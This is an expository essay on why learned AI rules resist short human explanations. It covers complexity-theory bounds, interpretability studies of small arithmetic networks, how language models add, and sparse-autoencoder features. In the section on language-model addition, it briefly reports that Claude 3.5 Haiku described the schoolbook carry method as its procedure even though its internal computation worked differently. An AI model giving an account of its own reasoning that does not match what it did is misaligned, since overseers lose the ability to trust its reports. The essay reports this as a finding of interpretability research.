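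Kolmogorov complexity measures a rule by the length of its shortest program, which largely ignores how hard the program's language is for a person to learn. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) restates a standard theorem that switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the program computes. The fixed amount is the length of a translator between the two languages, and mathematicians can ignore it when they compare very long programs. For a person, though, the translator might be a dictionary of thousands of unfamiliar concepts, and learning it might be the whole difficulty.

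It can be very hard to tell whether a rule has no short statement or has one that nobody has found. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, mention the world record for memorising π, which is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. Someone who didn't recognise those digits would probably conclude that they had no pattern, but a short program can print them all.

No general method can determine whether a learned rule has a short description, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string of bits. Suppose one could. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above some number larger than the combined length of the two programs, say a trillion bits. The two programs together would then describe that string in fewer than a trillion bits, which contradicts its complexity. Researchers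 can therefore prove that a trained network has a short description by producing one, but they generally can't prove that it has none. Repeated failure to find one is weak evidence, because some long statements become much shorter as people understand a subject better, as mathematical proofs do.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys drew a similar distinction when writing about computer simulations. He called a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps relevant to judging whether its result is right. It is essentially opaque if that person could never know them all because of the kind of being they are. Newton's imaginary model would be opaque to him, but its subject would not be essentially opaque, since he could have discovered the law. Opacity in Humphreys's sense depends on the knower, so the same process could be opaque to a person but not to another kind of being.

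Statisticians had already argued about whether a predictive rule needs to be intelligible. In 2001 Leo Breiman described two cultures in his field. Some statisticians assume a fairly simple model of how nature produced the data and estimate its parameters, while others treat that process as unknown and look for any method that predicts well. Breiman thought statisticians had relied too heavily on assumed models, since conclusions drawn from a model that fits nature badly may be wrong, even if people can state the model. Hooker and Hooker cite him for the more radical view that science could do without theories entirely. They find that view hard to refute on practical grounds, but they value an intelligible account of what the world contains for its own sake.

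### Counting rules and texts

Counting shows that most possible rules have no short statement. A rule that takes 20 yes-or-no inputs can answer either yes or no to each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of inputs. There are therefore 2^1,048,576 possible rules, and specifying an arbitrary one takes about a million bits.

A text of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits per character, holds 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2^8,000 such texts. For any fixed way of reading them, each text describes at most one rule. Of the 2^1,048,576 possible rules, the share with a 1,000-character description is therefore at most 2^(−1,040,576), which is effectively zero. A better language or a better-informed reader can change which rules the texts describe, but cannot raise this limit.

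Allowing a text to be wrong on up to a quarter of the inputs hardly helps. A random rule matches any given text on about half of the inputs. An inequality that Rao uses shows that the chance of a match on at least three quarters of them is at most e^(−2²⁰/8), or about 2^(−189,000). With 2^8,000 possible texts, the chance that any of them matches this closely is still below 2^(−181,000).

Rao claims a similar result, with a minimum error of 25 per cent, for explanations almost as long as the full table, but that can't be right. An explanation that stored 60 per cent of the table and answered "no" everywhere else would be wrong on about half of the remaining 40 per cent, which is an error of about 20 per cent.

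A more serious weakness of the counting argument, when applied to machine learning, is that most of the rules it counts can't be learned from examples. If every answer in the table is random, a model trained on half of them can only guess the other half. Such rules therefore don't work in the sense of generalising.

This problem disappears if only 17 of the 20 inputs matter and the answer to each of their 131,072 combinations is random. Each combination then appears eight times in the full table, once for each setting of the three irrelevant inputs. A program that sees a random half of the table can identify those three inputs, because any other choice would almost certainly group together cases with conflicting answers. It can then answer an unseen case by copying the answer from any of the seven other cases that match it on the 17 relevant inputs. All seven will be missing from its data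 for only about one unseen case in 128. If it guesses in those cases, it will get about 99.6 per cent of unseen cases right.

The program generalises almost perfectly, but its rule still takes about 131,000 bits to specify, 16 times as many as a 1,000-character text can hold. The calculation for approximate descriptions also still applies, so for almost every rule of this kind, no text of that length gets three quarters of the answers right. A learned rule can therefore generalise very well without having a short statement, even an approximate one.

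This shows only what is possible. Real data are not random tables, and training seems to favour rules that are simple for the network, though these may still be long by a person's standard. The million-bit rule in the earlier example of a description-length guarantee would fill 125 of these 1,000-character texts.

### How much must a short explanation get wrong?

Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model. Rao's "complexity gap theorem" states that if the explanation's Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two give different outputs for at least one input.

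The proof is short. If g and f agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the short program for g would also compute f. Then K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. The theorem is correct, but it does little more than restate the definition of Kolmogorov complexity.

Rao's minimum for the worst-case error also doesn't show how often the explanation is wrong. It is only the smallest difference that changing a single output can make. For yes-or-no answers, the worst-case error is the same whether the explanation is wrong for one input or for half of them.

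Suppose a rule with 20 inputs answers "yes" exactly when the first input is on, except in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, where it gives the opposite answer. Specifying the exceptions takes about 11,500 bits, so almost no rule of this kind can be stated exactly in 1,000 characters. But the sentence "answer yes when the first input is on" is right in 99.9 per cent of cases. That may be accurate enough, unless mistakes on the exceptions would be dangerous, as they could be if the exceptions were patients with a serious allergy.

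Rao's explanation error function gives the lowest error that any explanation of a given length can achieve. For the rule with 1,000 exceptions, the error falls to 0.1 per cent after one sentence. For a random rule, it starts at about a half and falls slowly until the explanation is nearly as long as the table. Both exact rules are too long for the text, but only the random one has no accurate short summary. Nobody knows what this curve looks like for a large trained network. Finding a good short summary would show that the error falls early, but failing to find one would not show that none exists.

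Rao also considers smooth rules, where a small change in the inputs can only make a small change in the output. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, and the output never changes by more than the distance between the old and new inputs. Anyone can describe such a rule approximately by dividing the space of inputs into small cubes and listing one output for each. Keeping every error below 0.05 takes 225 squares for two inputs and about 1.1 quadrillion cubes for ten. Rao suggests this is partly why models with many inputs are so hard to explain. But this method gives only an upper limit on the length of description needed, and some smooth rules have much shorter descriptions. For example, the average of ten inputs is a smooth rule that the word "average" describes exactly.

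### A bound on completely faithful explanations

Suzuki and Wang set out to prove a limit that also takes the model's performance into account. Their theorem covers language models and other models that assign a probability Q(y|x) to output y for input x. They call a text a completely faithful explanation if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to calculate the model's probabilities to any desired precision. An explanation may cover the whole model or only its behaviour on one input.

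Let e be such an explanation for input x, with |e| characters of at most L bits each. Let C(y|x) be the conditional complexity of the output, which is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. Measured in bits and averaged over the inputs and outputs that actually occur, the theorem is:

average of −log₂ Q(y|x) + average of [L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1)] ≥ average of C(y|x) + c

The first term is the log-loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the outputs that occur. The constant c depends on the interpreter and the programming language, but not on the model.

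The proof works by compression. The interpreter can calculate the model's probabilities from the explanation. A coding method similar to the arithmetic coding described earlier can then specify y using about −log₂ Q(y|x) more bits. The explanation, those extra bits and some fixed software together form a program that prints y. By definition, this program can't be shorter than C(y|x). The logarithm in the formula accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

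Suzuki and Wang conclude that if a model performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both short and completely faithful. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of the model's behaviour that matter for its use.

The inequality is correct but often too weak to support that conclusion. The complexity C(y|x) can't be much greater than the length of y, because a program can contain y and print it. For a yes-or-no answer, this limit is one bit plus a constant, so almost any explanation is long enough to satisfy the inequality. For example, "yes with probability 0.93" can be a very short and completely faithful explanation of what a diagnostic model does with one patient, but a doctor can't learn the reasons for the prediction from it.

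The theorem can have more force for longer outputs. A 2,000-character answer in ASCII, which uses 7 bits per character, has at most 14,000 bits, so the theorem never implies that the explanation must be much longer than the answer. The constant c weakens the theorem further because, in the proof, it subtracts three times the length of the interpreter program. An interpreter of about 600 bytes therefore cancels all 14,000 bits, and an interpreter for explanations in ordinary English would be far longer than that.

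A tighter proof could subtract the interpreter's length roughly once instead of three times, but no proof could ignore it, because an interpreter might have the whole model built in. The phrase "the usual model" would then be a complete explanation. So the length of an explanation is meaningful only relative to what its reader already knows.

The theorem also depends on why the outputs are complex. If they are complex only because they are unpredictable, the log-loss already accounts for that, and the inequality places no limit on the explanation. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this and show that the complexity can exceed the unpredictability by any amount. In their example, the environment always outputs the same long, patternless string. A model that reproduces it with certainty has zero log-loss, so the explanation must in effect contain the string. The theorem is strongest in cases like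 this, where a model reliably produces long outputs full of stored information, such as a page from a telephone directory.

The same reasoning gives a stronger result for an explanation of the whole model. Suppose a model gives all 1,048,576 answers of a random rule on 20 inputs correctly and with certainty. If the complete list of answers counts as a single output, its complexity is about a million bits, so an explanation of the whole model must be about that long, provided the interpreter is short. This is the counting argument again, and it shows that the result for yes-or-no answers is weak because it treats each answer separately.

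It is still unknown whether real tasks are complex in this sense. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the theorem would no longer be an obstacle if someone wrote a short program that produced excellent text. They consider this unlikely, because nothing generated text well enough before large language models, but such a program may exist without anyone having found it. The theorem also covers only completely faithful explanations, so it sets no limit on one that is right 99 per cent of the time, a case they leave for future work.

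### Exact descriptions that explain nothing

The code and parameters of any trained model describe it completely and exactly. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night at an ordinary 238 words per minute would read about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the parameters once would take 14 years.

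A trained model often has an exact description much shorter than the model itself. The training code, the training data and the random seed together determine the model, as long as the hardware and software repeat every calculation exactly, so anyone who already has the data needs only the code and the seed. But a programmer may understand every line of that code and still not know which properties of an input affect the model's answer. To find out what the model does in a new case, she would have to train it and then run it.

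The small transformer that learned division modulo 97 is an extreme example. Its parameters take up about 12.8 million bits, at 32 bits each, but a few lines of code can generate its training data. With a standard software library, a few pages of code would probably be enough to reproduce the trained network exactly, so the network is simple by the measure Rao uses. But someone reading that code could not tell that the network would suddenly generalise after a long delay, or how it would work out an answer. Neel Nanda and colleagues had to analyse the internal workings of a similar network to learn how it does arithmetic.

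## Which learned rules have been written down in full?

Researchers have come closest to a complete description with small neural networks trained on arithmetic. The best-known example is a transformer that learned to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how it reaches its answers in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the procedure inside a network from its parameters and internal signals.

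People already knew how the outputs depend on the inputs, since the task is just to add two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Nanda and colleagues recovered the steps the network takes to compute this, which are very different from the ones people use.

The network had one layer and about 227,000 parameters. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. After a long delay, it also got nearly all the other sums right, an example of grokking.

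### Adding on a circle

Write w for 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network then works as follows:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number a goes to the angle wa, which the network stores as cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. It adds the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
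3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc). The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.
4. It does this for several frequencies at once, adds up the scores for each c, and picks the highest total.

With k = 1, the number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. The angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the angle for 37. Because angles repeat every 360 degrees, the network never has to subtract 113.

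One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 14 alone, 37 scores 1, while 29 and 45 score 0.998, because they are 8 away from 37 and 14 × 8 = 112 steps is almost a full turn of 113. With k = 35, the same two candidates score −0.99. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 21 and 53, score 2.59.

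### Testing the account by removing parts

Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network's signals rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the network's representation of its inputs, and the later parts of the network used five of those. A weighted sum of five cosine terms, one for each of these frequencies, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

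A formula can fit a network's scores without matching how the network produces them, so they also removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the loss:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten signals that carry those frequencies | 0.00000012 |
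| Remove those ten signals and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Without the ten signals, the network's loss was higher than 4.73, the loss from giving every answer the same probability. Removing everything except those signals slightly improved its performance. Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss a great deal, but removing any other frequency did no harm.

This is strong evidence that the account covers nearly everything that makes the network accurate. It doesn't cover the whole network, because the other 79 neurons did not fit a single frequency as closely. But people can write down the recovered method, since someone with a calculator could apply it without running the network.

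### Another method for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can solve this task in another way. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied the attention mechanism, which normally lets a transformer adjust how much weight it gives to each input. Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the method above, which the researchers call the Clock. Networks whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight used a different method, the Pizza.

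The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but takes the point halfway between the two being added. On an ordinary clock face, where 12 counts as 0, the sums 1 + 3, 0 + 4 and 8 + 8 all give 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to. The method needs averages and absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. The Clock method has to multiply one input's cosine by the other's, which attention makes easier.

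For one frequency, the Pizza method gives candidate c the score

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is close to zero when the two numbers are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the lines meet. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

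The two methods should therefore produce different patterns of confidence. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in an equal-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. One circle gave the right answer for only 32.8 per cent of sums, but three together reached 91.4 per cent, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

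As Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from equal to ordinary, the networks switched from the Pizza method to the Clock method. Wider networks switched later, and some networks may have used both methods. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve. The researchers left detailed analysis of those methods to later work.

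McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, but the networks do something similar. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates that score almost the same, as 29, 37 and 45 do at k = 14, and a few frequencies together leave only one.

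They also prove how many frequencies this takes, assuming that each neuron responds to a single one. With n numbers and m randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a lead above a tenth of the maximum score when there are n = 113 numbers, and ten are enough when n = 113,000. In experiments, the number of frequencies in Clock, Pizza and simpler networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) makes the related proposal that the different designs compute the same geometric map through different intermediate steps.

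These researchers partly disagree about how much detail an account should include. Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm if it is described as "combine several periodic clues". But only the more detailed description predicts that a Pizza network will be least confident about numbers that are nearly opposite, which helps show where the network might fail.

### Rearranging five objects

Another dispute concerns networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, and doing one after another always gives the same result as one of the 120. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai and colleagues extended the circle method to this task. They proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the result with the matrix for each candidate answer.

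Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrix is a single number. In their account, most neurons check simple facts about the result, such as whether the object in place 5 ends up in place 1. One part of such a neuron's input depends on where the first rearrangement sends that object, and the other depends on which place the second rearrangement moves to place 1. The two parts cancel exactly when those places match. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, are enough to identify any rearrangement.

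They tested the account on 128 networks. If the account is right, reversing the sign of one part of the input should stop the parts from cancelling, and doing this cut accuracy to zero. Reversing the signs of both parts should make no difference, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The neurons output zero for both a match and a negative total, so a zero is ambiguous. Making them output the absolute value of the total instead removed the ambiguity and improved the networks' predictions.

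In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both groups had noticed something real, but neither had explained how the neurons combine to give the answer. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's tests on a network that could not have worked as Stander described, and the results still supported Stander's account. Passing those tests was therefore weak evidence for it.

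In their own account, the network uses a small set of points that the rearrangements shuffle among themselves, with one neuron for each pair of points. One such set has five points and needs 25 neurons, while another has ten and needs 100. This difference would explain why Chughtai's team had seen networks learn the five-point set much more often.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Nanda, Zhong and Stander all had good experimental evidence, but each left something for later researchers to find or dispute. Jason Gross and colleagues applied a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using explanations of a network to prove that it reaches at least a certain accuracy. Anyone can prove a small network's accuracy without understanding it by running it on every possible input. Someone who understands the network should be able to find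 a shorter proof, because they can skip much of that work.

Wu and colleagues applied the idea to rearrangements in three steps:

1. They use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. They calculate how far the right answer leads every wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. They calculate how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.

If the right answer leads by at least 3 points and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 2, the real network must be right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which the proof can show this. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, because the third step measures how far the real network departs from the explanation. The method therefore favours explanations that are both accurate and simple, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out.

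Their explanation implies that the idealised network treats all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements alike, so a single run is enough to check it. They trained 100 networks and compared three ways of proving their accuracy:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Use the account of Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Use Stander's account | 0% | not given |

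The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent because it was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the other half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with a guarantee of zero did not match their account. Some, for example, had neurons missing for certain pairs of points. They conclude that they understand only about half of the networks, although all 100 differ only in their random starts.

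A weak guarantee is less informative than a strong one, because someone has to translate the explanation into a proof by hand and may do it too pessimistically. Wu and colleagues accept that this may have happened with their translation of Stander's account. The account does describe real properties of the neurons, though it guarantees nothing.

Gross and colleagues studied an even simpler task, finding the largest number in a short list, using a one-layer, attention-only transformer. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding allowed shorter proofs, but they could not shorten one part of the proof much. The main obstacle was that the real network differed from their explanation in many small ways that followed no pattern. A proof has to assume the worst about such differences. A hundred errors of 0.1 each could add up to 10, although they would typically add up to about 1 if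 their signs were random. A larger network would have many more of these errors, and the guarantee could easily disappear. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of the typical case instead.

Proofs of this kind also need an exact definition of the right answer. Mathematicians have one for rearrangements, but nobody has exactly defined when a photograph shows a cat.

### How language models add

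Large language models learn ordinary addition from text, along with everything else. Researchers have proposed three accounts of how these models add, all based on models released in 2024 or earlier.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied how several open models, including Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J, do arithmetic. They swapped internal signals between different sums to find which parts of the model affected the answer, then examined what made individual neurons respond. Many neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or with a certain last digit. Each one raised the scores of the answers that fitted its pattern, and the right answer usually ended up with the highest score. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a particular sum made the model much more likely to get that sum wrong. Nikankin and colleagues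 call this a "bag of heuristics" rather than one algorithm.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For 36 + 59, the circle that repeats every 10 puts 6 at 216 degrees and 9 at 324 degrees. These angles add up to a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 95. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the models' internal signals with points from the fitted helix, the models still got most sums right. They propose that the models add angles in this way, using a version of the Clock algorithm, but they could not work out exactly how the neurons turn two helices into the helix for the sum.

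Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same sum, 36 + 59, through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute network with parts that are easier to interpret, then checked their findings by suppressing the corresponding signals in the real model. One path estimated the size of the answer, and another computed the last digit from 6 and 9. Together these determine the answer, because the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5 is 95.

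When the model was asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. That method is correct, but it doesn't match what the researchers found inside the model.

The first two accounts both cover GPT-J and Pythia, so different models can't explain the difference between them. They may be describing the same thing at different levels. A neuron that responds to one angle on the circle that repeats every 10 will respond to answers with a particular last digit, which would look like one of Nikankin's heuristics. Haiku's two paths also fit this picture, with the short circles giving the last digit and the straight line giving the rough size.

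The three accounts differ more clearly on whether one procedure covers every sum. A model that rotates angles should treat all pairs of numbers in much the same way, but one that uses a collection of separate heuristics could fail on some pairs. Nobody has yet turned any of the accounts into a complete procedure that predicts all of a model's answers, including its mistakes. Some models may also use several methods at once. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) regard this as an important difference between language models and human thinking.

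### Why the small cases worked

Stander and colleagues list the advantages they had over anyone who studies a real-world model: their network was small, its task had one right answer for every input, and they could test every input. Nanda and colleagues could likewise check all 12,769 sums in their task. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. Even with a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens, which Morris and colleagues used to measure memorisation, there are about 10²¹² possible sequences of 64 tokens.

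Existing mathematics helped just as much. Mathematicians had already listed all the subgroups, which are self-contained families of rearrangements, for five objects (156) and six (1,455). Once Stander and colleagues suspected that neurons were tracking subgroups, they could compare every neuron with every subgroup. They still found the project difficult, and the mechanism surprised them.

In *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay defending mathematics funding, Park (2026) argues that people could decode the modular-addition network only because they could recognise Fourier structure. The Pizza method is a partial counterexample, because nobody had described it before Zhong and colleagues found it. But they found it in networks that arranged numbers in circles, a pattern they already knew to look for, and they did not explain the networks that arranged numbers differently.

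A learned rule may lack a complete account even when the network is small and the mathematics is familiar. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) still described fully understanding how transformers do modular addition as a challenge, particularly in theory. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain one small network with a single mechanism, and they expect larger models to require automated methods. Gichoya and colleagues had a harder problem when they tried to find out how networks recognise race in X-rays, because they had no known procedure for the task and no complete list of possible ones to check.

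## How much of a large language model can be put into words?

A large language model is too big to check on every input, so researchers have mostly started with its parts. They look for units inside the model that each do something a person can name, and hope to build an account of the whole model from them.

Putting a model into words can mean any of the following, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others:

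- Labelling a part means saying what it responds to, or what it contributes to the answer.
- Explaining how parts combine means saying how they produce an answer together.
- Predicting behaviour means using the description to say what the model will do with a new input, without running the model.

Nanda and colleagues largely managed all of these for the small network that adds modulo 113. For large language models, most published evidence concerns labelling.

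### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron in a language model combines signals from earlier in the network into a single number, its activation, which adjusts the signals that later layers receive. Labelling a neuron by what its most strongly activating texts have in common often fails, because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the image network Inception v1, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

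The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping those features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. For example, dog, apple, heart, chair and bread could sit at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees on a circle. When a concept is present, neuron A's activation is the cosine of the concept's angle and neuron B's is the sine.

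A later layer can check for a concept by multiplying A by the cosine of that concept's angle and B by its sine, then adding the two. It subtracts 0.31 from the total and counts anything below zero as zero. The results are:

| Concepts present | Neuron A | Neuron B | Dog | Apple | Heart | Chair | Bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
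| Dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later layer correctly identifies any concept that appears alone, but misidentifies a dog and a heart together as an apple. Someone who looked only at neuron A would find that its activation rises for dogs, apples and bread, which seem to have nothing in common.

Overlap causes little interference if the concepts rarely occur together. If each of the five appears independently in 1 per cent of texts, two or more will appear together in only about one text in 1,000. If each appears in half of all texts, that rises to 81 per cent. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so a network could represent many more of them by letting them overlap.

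### Splitting the signals into features

If features overlap, researchers need to look for directions, meaning particular combinations of neurons, instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train to find these directions. It takes a list x of activations from one place in the model and turns it into a much longer list f of feature strengths. It then tries to rebuild x from f:

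f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt signal x̂. The second penalises feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers choose λ to set the balance. They also fix the lengths of the directions in W₂, since otherwise training could shrink every fᵢ and compensate by making the weights in W₂ larger. In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder with five features should learn the five directions of the pentagon, because it then needs only one feature for most texts. A person or another language model then labels each feature from the texts that activate it.

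Anthropic scaled this up in 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) recounts that the researchers found millions of features in one layer, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified that feature, the model brought up the bridge even in answers where it was irrelevant. This is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes, rather than just being active when the topic comes up.

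The study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Adly Templeton and colleagues, reports that the rebuilt signals left up to 35 per cent of the variation in the original ones unexplained. It also reports that Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest autoencoder, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60 per cent of them. According to Exame, Anthropic also acknowledged that a map of what a model represents doesn't explain all of its calculations.

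The missing part affects the model's predictions. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that replacing the real signals at one layer with an autoencoder's version usually made the predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He extrapolated these figures from scaling curves, and Neel Nanda replied that the right curve is hard to find. An account of how parts combine would need autoencoders at many layers at once, which could reduce accuracy further.

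Engels, Riggs and Tegmark studied the remainder in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A linear formula applied to the original signal could predict about half of the remainder, and more than 90 per cent of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders mostly struggled with the same passages as smaller ones, which would be surprising if the remainder consisted only of rare features that a larger autoencoder could learn. The half that the formula couldn't predict seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features than the half it could.

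Even an autoencoder that left nothing out might not produce a description people could read. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that a model's computation could consist entirely of basic units, many of which match no concept that people have. A complete list of the units would then include many with no useful label.

### Do the labels hold?

In 2024 and 2025, researchers found that many feature labels were much less accurate than they had seemed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature labelled "God" in a small model with 512 neurons. A feature like this might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no evident connection to its label. Teams that mapped the same model also got different features.

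A feature may fail to activate on text that fits its label, or it may activate on text that doesn't. Looking only at the texts that activate it most strongly won't reveal the first problem and can easily hide the second. In a reply to Bushnaq, the researcher Leo Gao proposed judging autoencoders partly by whether people can state necessary and sufficient conditions for each feature to activate. Such conditions would rule out both problems.

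Researchers often score a description of a neuron by having a language model use it to predict the neuron's activity. In detection, the model reads the description and predicts which passages will activate the neuron. In simulation, it estimates how strongly the neuron will activate at each token, and the score depends on how closely these estimates track the real activations. Both methods can test the description on text its writer has not seen, as a test set does for a trained model.

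The choice of test passages can greatly change a detection score. Suppose a neuron activates on one in 1,000 passages of ordinary text, and its description matches all of those passages and 1 per cent of the others. On a test set where half the passages activate the neuron, the description classifies 99.5 per cent of passages correctly. On ordinary text, only about 9 per cent of the passages it matches activate the neuron.

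A high score doesn't prove that researchers have found something the network learned, either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it tested a huge number of locations without correcting for chance. At a threshold of one in 1,000, for example, 10,000 tests on noise will produce about ten false positives.

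Méloux and colleagues report that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. A random network turns the same word into the same signal each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Paris" that reflects the text rather than any training. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is. A random network is the obvious comparison, since a label that scores equally well there provides little evidence of what the trained model learned.

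### The case that networks are already clean

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to make polysemantic neurons famous. He now holds, as a working hypothesis, that the meanings of most seemingly jumbled neurons are in fact related, and that researchers can study neurons directly, without an autoencoder.

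Cammarata's best-known example is the neuron for cats and cars. He looked at its pictures again and decided that it detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car both have. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also reacts to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it activates for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because almost any two pictures have something in common, so a description invented to fit only a few can easily overfit.

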